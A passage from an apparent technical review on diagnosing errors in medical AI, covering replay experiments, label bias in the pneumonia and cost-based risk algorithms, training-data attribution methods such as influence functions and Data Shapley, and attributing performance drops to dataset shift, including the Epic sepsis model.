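The results are a reason not to trust older heatmaps on these models, but they don't show that MedFocus can explain errors. Every test case was a correct answer, because the researchers had no way to know the right region for a wrong answer. The models were also fairly small, and few of their answers passed all three checks. For one model, only 2.3% of the original questions did. A list of body parts also doesn't include metal markers or lettering, so an investigator would have to add them to catch a model that relies on them.

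### Replaying a system with one part changed

A hospital's AI assistant may combine a language model, a prompt with standing instructions, retrieved documents, and tools that look up test results. Any of these can cause a wrong answer. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for identifying which one did, developed for Meituan's food-delivery customer-service system.

After reviewers confirm that a conversation went wrong, investigators gather the full record, including the instructions and tool results the model received. Where feasible, they replay the conversation, changing the model, the instructions or the tool set-up one at a time. If they can't isolate the cause, they record several causes or "unknown". Jiang and colleagues warn against blaming an instruction just because it changed shortly before the failure.

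They also look for the earliest fault. If a tool returned bad data and the model then made mistakes, they send the case to the people who maintain the tool, because the model's decisions depended on that data. Over five rounds of improvement, the share of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. Those rounds included retraining the model, so the fall doesn't show how often the replays identified the right cause.

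The same approach would suit a hospital that saves its assistant's inputs. Suppose an assistant recommends a full dose of a drug for a patient whose failing kidneys can't clear it. An investigator replays the request 20 times for each of these changes:

| What changes | Wrong dose, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The current dosing guideline replaces an outdated one | 17 |
| Today's kidney result replaces last month's | 2 |
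| The prompt adds an instruction to check kidney function | 16 |
| Today's cholesterol result replaces last month's | 18 |

In this imagined case, the old kidney result caused most of the errors. The cholesterol row shows that a newer result does not change the answer just because it is newer. The hospital should find out why the tool returned last month's result, because retraining the model would not fix that fault. The outdated guideline may still matter, so the investigator should also keep the correct kidney result in the input, replace the guideline with the current one, and see whether the remaining errors disappear.

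Changing one part at a time can miss a cause when two faults are each enough to produce the error. If the old guideline and the old kidney result would each lead to the full dose, replacing either one alone changes nothing. Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since five suspected parts have 32 combinations, or 640 runs at 20 runs each. A practical compromise is to replace all the suspected parts at once, confirm that the error disappears, then put the old versions back one by one.

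Changing an early input can also change the steps that follow. With a different kidney result, the assistant might search for different documents before it answers. The investigator should rerun those searches to measure the full effect of the change, or keep the original documents to test only how the model uses the result in its final answer.

If a model still makes the error after every correction to the prompt, documents and tool results, but another model answers correctly from the same material, the fault is probably in the first model. The investigator then has to look at how that model was trained.

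## Tracing errors to training data and labels

Changing a model's inputs and rerunning it can show what the model responds to, but not why it learned to respond that way. To find that out, an investigator has to look at the cases and labels behind the model. Three faults there are easy to confuse:

- Some examples are wrong or missing. A scan of a broken hip has the label "no fracture", or the data contain almost no patients with deformed bones.
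- Treatment changed the outcome. The label correctly records that a patient survived, but the patient survived because of care that the model has no information about.
- The label measures the wrong thing. Every value is accurate, but clinicians wanted to predict something else.

Checking labels one by one can reveal mislabeled examples, but not outcomes that treatment changed or labels that measure the wrong thing, because in both of those cases each label accurately records what it measures.

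### Outcomes changed by treatment

The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma came from a US project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues write in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

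The researchers found the asthma rule through a less accurate model that people could read. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that they took the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. He also notes in slides from 2017 that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

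Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, 5% die with it, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records show only the 5% death rate for patients with asthma, so a model trained on them predicts that these patients are at lower risk than average. If a hospital then sent them home, 20% of them would die. Hospitals can't measure that 20% rate directly without withholding intensive care from people who need it.

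Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair the neural network, all with drawbacks. Developers could retrain it without any asthma patients, but it would not learn from their cases. They could remove asthma as an input, but other inputs, such as wheezing, might still partly indicate it. They could relabel every asthma patient as having died, but that would equate intensive care with death. In a logistic regression, they could change the weight for asthma directly, although someone would have to choose the new value.

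The researchers knew about the asthma pattern only because another model had revealed it. The project rejected the neural network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got more intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

The 2015 study supports that caution. It reanalysed data from 14,199 of the project's patients, using a model that fits a separate risk curve to each of 46 inputs and also accounts for a few pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but thought this needed further investigation. None of the inputs records intensive care, so the model alone could not confirm this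 explanation.

The curves also revealed missing values. The records gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, predicted a lower risk of death, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look well. A model that uses this pattern relies partly on the doctors' judgement, and would lose that information in a hospital that tests everyone.

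### A label that measured cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified for the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

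The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but measurements also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

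The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted its label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year, well. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked the predictions only against the label would have found little sign of bias.

The bias came from predicting cost instead of illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

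To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

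| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%, though the model was worse at finding expensive patients. Because only the label changed, the increase is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. The share is still far below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

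The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures come from rescoring past records, so they don't show how many more Black patients would have received help or whether their health would have improved.

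Review by doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score. A doctor considering one patient cannot see a disparity that appears only in comparisons of thousands of patients.

Finding a better label may not require a large data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same case to test AEquity, a measure based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. The researchers report that 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

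The choice of inputs can also matter. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the cost algorithm to study the effect of that choice. For instance, living near a clinic might predict higher spending without predicting worse health, so adding it as an input could make a model better at predicting cost but worse at finding the sickest patients.

### Estimating the influence of one training case

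When the suspected fault is in individual examples, an investigator can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's output. The most direct method is to leave one case out, retrain the model and compare the predictions for the patient in question:

influence of case i = f(x, weights trained without i) − f(x, weights trained on all cases)

Here f is the model's prediction and x is the new patient's data. If training takes an hour, repeating it for each of 10,000 images would take almost 14 months. Influence functions therefore estimate the change without retraining:

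influence of case i ≈ ∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓᵢ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇ℓᵢ describes how case i pulls on the weights. The loss ℓᵢ measures how badly the model fits the case's label, and the gradient ∇ lists how much that loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The pull is often strong when the label is wrong, because the other cases push the model towards a different answer.
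- H is the curvature of the total loss, or how sharply the model's fit worsens as the weights move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far the weights would move without case i. If many other cases hold a weight in place, it will hardly move.
- ∇f(x) lists how much the new patient's prediction would change if each weight increased slightly. The raised T means that the calculation multiplies each of these numbers by the matching movement in the weights and adds up the results.

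Suppose a very simple model gives everyone the same risk of pneumonia, and that risk is its only weight. One of its five training patients has the label "pneumonia", so the best-fitting risk is 20%. If the loss is half the squared error, that patient's gradient is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The curvature is 5, one for each patient, and the prediction rises one for one with the weight. The formula gives:

1 × 1/5 × (−0.8) = −0.16

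So the estimated fall in risk is 16 percentage points. Retraining without the patient lowers the risk to 0%, a fall of 20 points. The estimate is too small because H still includes the removed patient. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse a version that corrects this by dividing the estimate by one minus the case's own share of the curvature. Here that gives −0.16 / 0.8 = −0.20, which matches the result of retraining. With thousands of training patients, the correction is usually tiny.

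The calculation is harder for neural networks. For a network with a million weights, H contains a trillion numbers, so the software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training stopped at the best-fitting weights, which is rarely true of modern networks.

### Data Shapley and mislabelled chest X-rays

Removing one training case may not reveal a fault that several cases share. For example, if the training data contain two copies of a mislabelled scan, removing one changes little because the other is still there.

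Data Shapley avoids this by applying the Shapley method, described earlier for inputs, to training cases. In the formula, v(S) becomes the accuracy, on separate patients, of a model trained only on the cases in group S. If either of two identical scans would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, and adding the other would raise it no further, leave-one-out gives each scan a value of 0, while data Shapley gives each 5 percentage points. A negative value means a case tends to make the model less accurate. Because the values measure effects on overall accuracy, they are better suited to cleaning a data set than to explaining one patient's prediction.

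In *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value*, Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) tested the method on 2,000 training images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of X-rays. Its labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports. To save time, the researchers used an existing neural network to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained only a logistic regression to detect pneumonia from those numbers. They approximated each image's Shapley value. Three radiologists relabelled 300 of the images, and a majority vote decided each label.

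| | 100 lowest values | 100 highest values | 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, labelled as none | 52 | 0 | 16 |
| No pneumonia, labelled as pneumonia | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Total wrong labels | 65 | 22 | 20 |

Images with low values were often mislabeled. Removing the lowest-valued images also improved the model, whereas removing those ranked lowest by leave-one-out had little effect. However, the test images came from the same collection, so part of the improvement was in matching labels that are often wrong. The radiologists' labels may also be wrong, because pneumonia can be hard to distinguish from other diseases on an X-ray.

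A high value doesn't mean that a label is right. The 22 mislabeled X-rays among those with the highest values all showed some abnormality, such as a mass. Only 200 of the 2,000 training images had a pneumonia label, so any picture of an abnormal lung with that label may have helped the model. Training on such images might also lead the model to classify other lung diseases as pneumonia.

A ranking like this can save experts a lot of time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 images, with 300 of them (3%) mislabeled. Experts who checked 500 images at random would find about 15 of the wrong labels. If 30% of the 500 highest-ranked images are mislabeled, experts who checked those instead would find 150, half of the total. They would need to check about 5,000 images at random to find as many. After the corrections, 150 wrong labels would remain among the other 9,500 images, a rate of 1.6%.

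That example assumes that wrong labels are ten times as common among the images ranked for checking as in a random sample. In Tang and colleagues' test, they were just over three times as common in the lowest-valued 5% as in the random sample. At that ratio, 500 checks would find about 49 wrong labels here, still many more than the 15 found by checking at random. The ratio could not have reached ten in their data, because a fifth of the random images had wrong labels. *Data Shapley Value for Handling Noisy Labels* (2021) applied the method to chest CT scans for COVID-19 pneumonia.

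Ranking training examples by value is much less useful when the errors are consistent. If every hospital in the data labels scarred lungs as pneumonia, the model learns that rule, and because the test labels follow the same rule, the mislabelled images look valuable. Data Shapley would also not have revealed the fault in the cost algorithm, because records with accurate costs did help the algorithm predict cost.

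Data valuation also can't score patients who aren't in the data, but it can help developers decide what to collect more of. All 100 of the highest-valued X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, so a developer with limited money would probably gain more from extra X-rays of pneumonia than of healthy lungs.

### How accurate the estimates are

TRAK is a widely used method for estimating influence in large networks. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights, and compresses each case's gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations. Tong and colleagues calculated that both shortcuts can add a lot of error, especially when the compressed list is very short. TRAK's ranking of training cases can therefore differ substantially from the true one, but it still separates cases with a large influence from those with very little.

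An investigator can therefore use TRAK to choose 50 training scans to examine, but shouldn't conclude that the scan ranked first mattered more than the one ranked fifth. Even choosing scans this way has limited theoretical support, because the main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, and many neural networks have more.

Trajectory-based methods follow the training process, in which a network learns through many small updates, each based on a batch of examples. They estimate how leaving an example out of one update would have changed the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining without the example.

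Deng and colleagues found that existing methods were based on stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using only the current batch. Most developers now use AdamW, which also uses earlier batches and adjusts the step for each weight. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and true rankings before and after the researchers corrected this mismatch. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

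| Model | Size of updates | Wrong update method assumed | Actual method used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network for handwritten digits | Large | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network for handwritten digits | Small | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, an early language model | Large | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, an early language model | Small | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, a small language model | Large | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, a small language model | Small | 0.33 | 0.67 |

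The correction helped in every case, but the estimates still ranged from good to almost useless. The estimates were less accurate when updates were large and when many more updates followed the one being examined, so the influence of examples from early in training is harder to estimate. None of these tests used medical data. Before relying on such a ranking, a developer should retrain without a few of the suspected cases and check whether the predictions change as expected. Developers also have to save a record of the batches and update sizes during training, because the methods require it.

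### Tracing an error to part of an image

Data attribution may identify a training photograph without showing what in it mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, combine it with a saliency map. Their method first calculates how the network's weights would have to change to fit the new image better, then does the same for a training image. The more the two changes point in the same direction, the higher the score:

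score = cos(∇L(new image), ∇L(training image))

L is the loss, and the cosine is 1 when the directions are identical. The software then calculates how much the score would change if each pixel of the training image became slightly brighter, and draws the results as a map.

The map depends on the new image. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person if the new picture was of a person, and the dog if it was of a dog. In a skin classifier that mistakes surgeon's ink for cancer, such a map might highlight the ink in old melanoma photographs, showing the developer where the network had learned the association.

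Bacha and George report that their method revealed spurious correlations that ordinary attribution missed, but they worked with everyday photographs. They tested their maps by covering parts of the training images and retraining the model. A developer could test for the effect of the ink by covering it in the training images and retraining.

### Tracing an error to a training stage or data source

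Developers usually train language models in stages, which different organisations may carry out. For example, a company might train a general model, and a hospital might then train it further on its own notes. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how the finished model would have behaved without the updates from one stage. They report that their method identified stages associated with spurious correlations in image classification and in detecting abusive text.

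This could help the company and the hospital agree on who should fix an error. But the method adds up estimates for every update in a stage without retraining the model, so it shares some of the weaknesses of trajectory-based methods. If the hospital has kept a copy of the model from before its own training, a simpler test is to run the same case through both versions.

Another approach is to build a record of sources into the model. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a different tag to each of five data sets, including ChatDoctor, a collection of medical questions and answers. They trained the model on each example both in its normal form and with a special marker at the beginning and the source's tag at the end. When developers later add the marker to a question, the model gives its answer, then the tag of the data set it associates with that answer.

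On new questions from the same five sources, two models gave the right tag about 96% of the time, and the figure for ChatDoctor was about 98%. A smaller model trained only to recognise the sources did slightly better overall, at about 98%, but developers would have to run it as an additional program.

These figures show that the models can identify where a question came from, but not that the named data set caused the answer. The five sources cover very different subjects, and only one is medical, so a medical question is easy to match to its source. When Mo and colleagues made the models answer some questions with a single letter, tagging stayed accurate while methods that examined only the answer failed, but the question could still reveal the source. A harder test would use two medical data sets, one with a planted error, and check whether the tag names the data set that caused the model's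 mistake. The tags also name only whole data sets, so they can't identify an individual wrong record.

### How much access an investigator needs

In their medical algorithmic audit, Liu and colleagues give low priority to the training data themselves, which they say are commercially valuable and often too large to handle. They recommend a datasheet instead, in which the developer describes how it collected, selected and labelled the data.

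This advice is sensible for a hospital that wants to know where a model fails, but less convincing for finding the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that without an algorithm's training data, objective and method, outsiders can only guess why it treats groups differently. Their own study partly supports both positions. They needed to know that the label was cost, which they could have learned from a datasheet, and they needed health records for the patients the algorithm scored. They ran the relabelling experiment on the hospital's records, not on the manufacturer's national training set.

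| Fault | What an investigator needs | Who is best placed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The training cases and experts to recheck them | Developer |
| Missing kinds of patient | Numbers of each kind in the datasheet, and error rates in use | Developer and hospital together |
| Outcome changed by treatment | The label's definition, and clinicians who know how each group is treated | Hospital clinicians |
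| Label that measures the wrong thing | The label's definition, and a separate measure of health | Hospital or outside researchers |

Full access is therefore needed mainly to find wrong labels, and the developer can usually do that work. But a hospital shouldn't rely on the datasheet alone to judge how accurate the labels are. According to Tang and colleagues, the original documentation for ChestX-ray14 reported that 66% of its pneumonia labels were correct, but a later inspection of the images found that 50% were.

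A hospital could ask for a random sample of training cases instead of the whole collection. If its radiologists recheck 200 images and find 6 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% uncertainty range of about 1.4% to 6.4%. That is precise enough to distinguish a fairly clean data set from one with as many label errors as ChestX-ray14. A random sample would probably miss errors concentrated in a rare group, so the hospital should also request separate samples from any patient groups in which the model often fails.

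## Tracing a fall in performance to changes in deployment

A model trained on good data can still get worse after a hospital starts using it, because patients, machines and working habits change while the model stays the same, a problem called dataset shift. Several changes often happen together, so the hospital has to find out how much each one contributed before deciding what to fix.

### Kinds of dataset shift

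Five kinds of change matter most in medicine. Most of the examples here come from Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*.

- Patients: an algorithm developed at a university hospital to predict how rheumatoid arthritis would progress had an AUROC of 0.91 there, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.
- Prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease: flu is much more common in winter. Suppose a program detects 80% of flu cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. When 20% of patients have flu, 67% of its warnings are right. When 2% have flu, only 14% are.
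- Equipment: a hip fracture model, not the Adelaide one, had learned to rely on the make and model of the X-ray scanner. Its performance dropped when researchers compared patients matched on such details, so a new scanner could make it fail suddenly.
- Labelling practice: when the US moved to a new edition of the international disease codes, 1 in 6 diagnostic categories immediately became over 20% more or less common in insurance claims, although patients' health had not changed.
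- The form a disease takes: after a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people may come for tests with few or no symptoms. A model trained on patients with obvious symptoms could miss them.

In the flu example, the program still detects 80% of cases in summer. A hospital that tracked only the share of warnings that were correct would wrongly conclude that the program had deteriorated.

### What to check first

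The team should first check that the fall is real. If a model is right in 80% of 250 cases, the 95% uncertainty range is about 75% to 85%, so an apparent fall from 84% could be due to chance. The team also has to measure performance the same way before and after the apparent fall.

It can then look for the cause, starting with the quickest checks. Faults in the data feed come first because their effects can look like those of any other cause.

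1. Data feed and units. A normal creatinine (a kidney test) of 1.0 mg/dL is 88 in µmol/L. If the laboratory changes units and nobody converts the values, the hospital will seem to be full of patients with kidney failure.
2. Software version. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that deteriorated suddenly when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently.
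3. Case mix. The team compares patients' ages, diagnoses and wards before and after the fall, along with the share who have the disease.
4. Equipment. It compares error rates between scanners or laboratory machines.
5. Labels. Experts relabel a sample of old and new cases by a single rule. This matters because recorded diagnoses can change for administrative reasons. When US authorities introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight.
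6. Clinical practice. The team asks staff what they now do differently. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the timing of a laboratory order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did for up to 86% of tests. A new standard set of orders could therefore raise risk scores in patients who are no sicker.

These checks show what changed, but not how much each change lowered performance. If the team finds both a new scanner and a new labelling rule, it still doesn't know which had the larger effect.

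### Dividing the fall between its causes

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for dividing a change in performance between its causes. In an invented example, a model that detects disease on chest scans is right in 88% of cases at the developer's hospital but only 78% at a new one, a fall of 10 percentage points.

The hospitals differ in their mix of scanners and in how their radiologists label scans. A newer type of scanner takes 10% of the scans at the developer's hospital and 30% at the new one. On 30% of its scans, it shows faint spots that the older scanners don't, and the model never flags these spots. Radiologists label a third of them as disease at the developer's hospital and all of them at the new one.

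The team begins by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Here the graph is scanner → image → label. It lets the team write the probability of any case as a product of separate distributions:

P(scanner, image, label) = P(scanner) × P(image | scanner) × P(label | image)

The vertical bar means "given". The three distributions describe how often the hospital uses each scanner, what images each scanner produces, and how radiologists label those images. The method divides the fall in performance among these distributions, just as the Shapley method described earlier divides a risk score among its inputs.

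A coalition is any group of these distributions that the team switches to the new hospital's version, leaving the rest as they were. Its value is the resulting change in performance:

v(S) = performance with group S switched − performance at the developer's hospital

No real hospital combines the new mix of scanners with the old labelling rule, so the team has to estimate what would happen there. It does this by reweighting the developer's cases. The newer scanner's share has to rise from 10% to 30%, so each of its cases counts 3 times. Each case from an older scanner counts 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. The model is right on 90% of older scans and 70% of newer ones, which gives:

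0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

The scanner change alone therefore costs 4 points.

Most distributions are too complicated for a simple count. Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to guess which hospital a case came from, then turn the guesses into weights:

weight = odds(new hospital | variable and its causes) ÷ odds(new hospital | causes only)

The division removes differences between the hospitals that the causes already account for. Suppose the team has the same number of cases from each hospital. Of the images with faint spots, 75% come from the new hospital (odds of 3 to 1). Of the images with both faint spots and a disease label, 90% come from the new hospital (odds of 9 to 1). The weight for the label is 9 / 3 = 3, so each image with faint spots that the developer's radiologists labelled as disease counts 3 times. Those they labelled as healthy get a weight of 0.

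With these weights, the model is right on only 50% of newer scans. The labelling change alone therefore lowers accuracy by 2 points, to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. To switch both distributions, the team multiplies the two weights for each case, which gives the full fall of 10 points.

The drops in performance from each change alone add up to only 6 points. The other 4 points are lost because the new labelling rule affects faint spots, and the newer scanner reveals more of them. As before, each change's Shapley share is its average effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made.

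| Order | Scanner change costs | Labelling change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner first | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Labelling first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The scanner's share is 6 points and the labelling rule's is 4. The third distribution, the images that each scanner produces, did not change, so its share is zero. A share can also be negative if a change improved performance, partly offsetting the fall that other changes caused.

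As with the lactate value earlier, the effect of reversing one change can differ from that change's share of the fall in accuracy. Restoring only the old mix of scanners would raise accuracy by 8 points, although the scanner change's share of the fall is 6 points.

### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the team knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. They also assume that the shift consists of independent changes in one or more of the graph's distributions. Finally, they assume overlap, meaning that anything that occurs at the new hospital also occurs at the developer's. If the developer's hospital had no newer scanners, it would have no cases from them to count 3 times.

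Even with some overlap, the estimate can depend on very few patients. Out of 1,000 cases at the developer's hospital, only about 10 would have a faint spot labelled as disease, and with both changes each of them would count 9 times. The method also needs a performance measure that can be calculated for each case separately, such as accuracy. AUROC doesn't qualify because it compares pairs of patients.

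The graph matters because the same fall can have different causes under different graphs. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model predicts y by multiplying x by a fixed number φ. Suppose first that y causes x, as when the severity of an infection determines a patient's temperature, and infections become more severe. Then suppose that x causes y, as when smoking determines lung damage, and people smoke more. If the average of the cause rises from μ₁ to μ₂, the model's average squared error rises by the same amount in both situations:

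(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

With φ = 0.5 and an average that rises from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1 whether y causes x or x causes y. The whole increase is due to y if y causes x, and to x if x causes y. Data alone generally can't show which variable causes the other, so someone who knows the medicine has to decide.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with the wrong graph. They changed only the relationship between x and y. The method attributed the fall in performance to that relationship alone when the graph was correct, but divided it between two distributions when the arrow was reversed. The shares still added up to the total, so a team could not detect a wrong graph by checking the sum.

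### Tests on medical data

For their first medical test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using records from four hospitals in the US Midwest. They tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age should account for part of any decline.

They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a death counts as 1 and survival as 0. A lower score is better. The score was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this difference (29.5%) to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions' data together or on the Southern patients alone.

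The result is encouraging because the method found the planted change and acting on it helped. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the performance gap. The method attributed larger shares of the gap to changes in some other distributions, such as vital signs given age and demographics, but nobody knew how much those changes had really contributed.

The second test used microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. Zhang and colleagues trained a tumour detector on each hospital's images and tested it on images from the other four. Most of the loss in accuracy came from differences in the images, and little from how pathologists labelled them. But the graph had only two parts, image and label, so the method could not separate differences in staining or scanners from differences in patients.

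In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) extended the method to segmentation, in which a program outlines an area of an image. Their programs outlined brain lesions in MRI scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres, and seven experts had drawn the outlines used as labels. The researchers measured the loss in Dice score, which is 100% when the program's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0% when the two don't overlap.

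| Experiment | Share due to labelling | Share due to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one expert's outlines, test on another's | 7.4 ± 8.9 points | 1.6 ± 7.1 points |
| Train on three centres, test on the fourth | 2.6 ± 5.8 points | 6.5 ± 9.1 points |

On average, labelling accounted for the larger share of the fall in performance when the expert changed, and image acquisition did when the centre changed. The method should find this, since the researchers designed each experiment to change mainly one thing. But the spread is larger than the average in every cell, so the larger average share doesn't reliably identify the main cause in an individual comparison. Gordaliza and colleagues call for tests on artificial data in which the true shares are known.

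### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs and needs quick treatment. Epic, which also makes the deterioration model used at Stanford, sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters.

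Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from University of Michigan IHPI, reports that researchers at the university tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them, missed 44 and raised false alerts for about 160 other patients.

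The Michigan researchers changed the label as well as the hospital, so the move alone may not explain the model's fall in performance. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

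In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and changed only which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
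| Also before clinicians ordered sepsis tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and hospital are the same in every row, so dataset shift can't explain the differences. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so some of its apparent success may have come from recognising patients doctors were already treating. Earlier predictions are also based on fewer measurements, which probably accounts for part of the drop. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of this version. The 0.47 matches the strictest row of the table, so the range partly reflects differences in method.

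### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, Michigan turned the sepsis alerts off because too many were false. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes this to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Dataset shift is plausible here, since COVID-19 also causes fever. But the pandemic can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because the patients in that study were in hospital before it began.

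Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, which means 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43 / 0.65). Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and would have triggered more alerts even if the model worked as well as before. Alert counts alone can't show whether the model had also become less accurate. The researchers would also need to know what share of alerts were correct before and after the onset of COVID-19.

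### Differences between hospitals and versions

Performance also varies between hospitals that use the same version. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The first version performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. These features tend to occur together, so nine hospitals are too few to show which of them matters.

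Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, was trained with a different definition of sepsis, and can be retrained on each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The last column of the table uses the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

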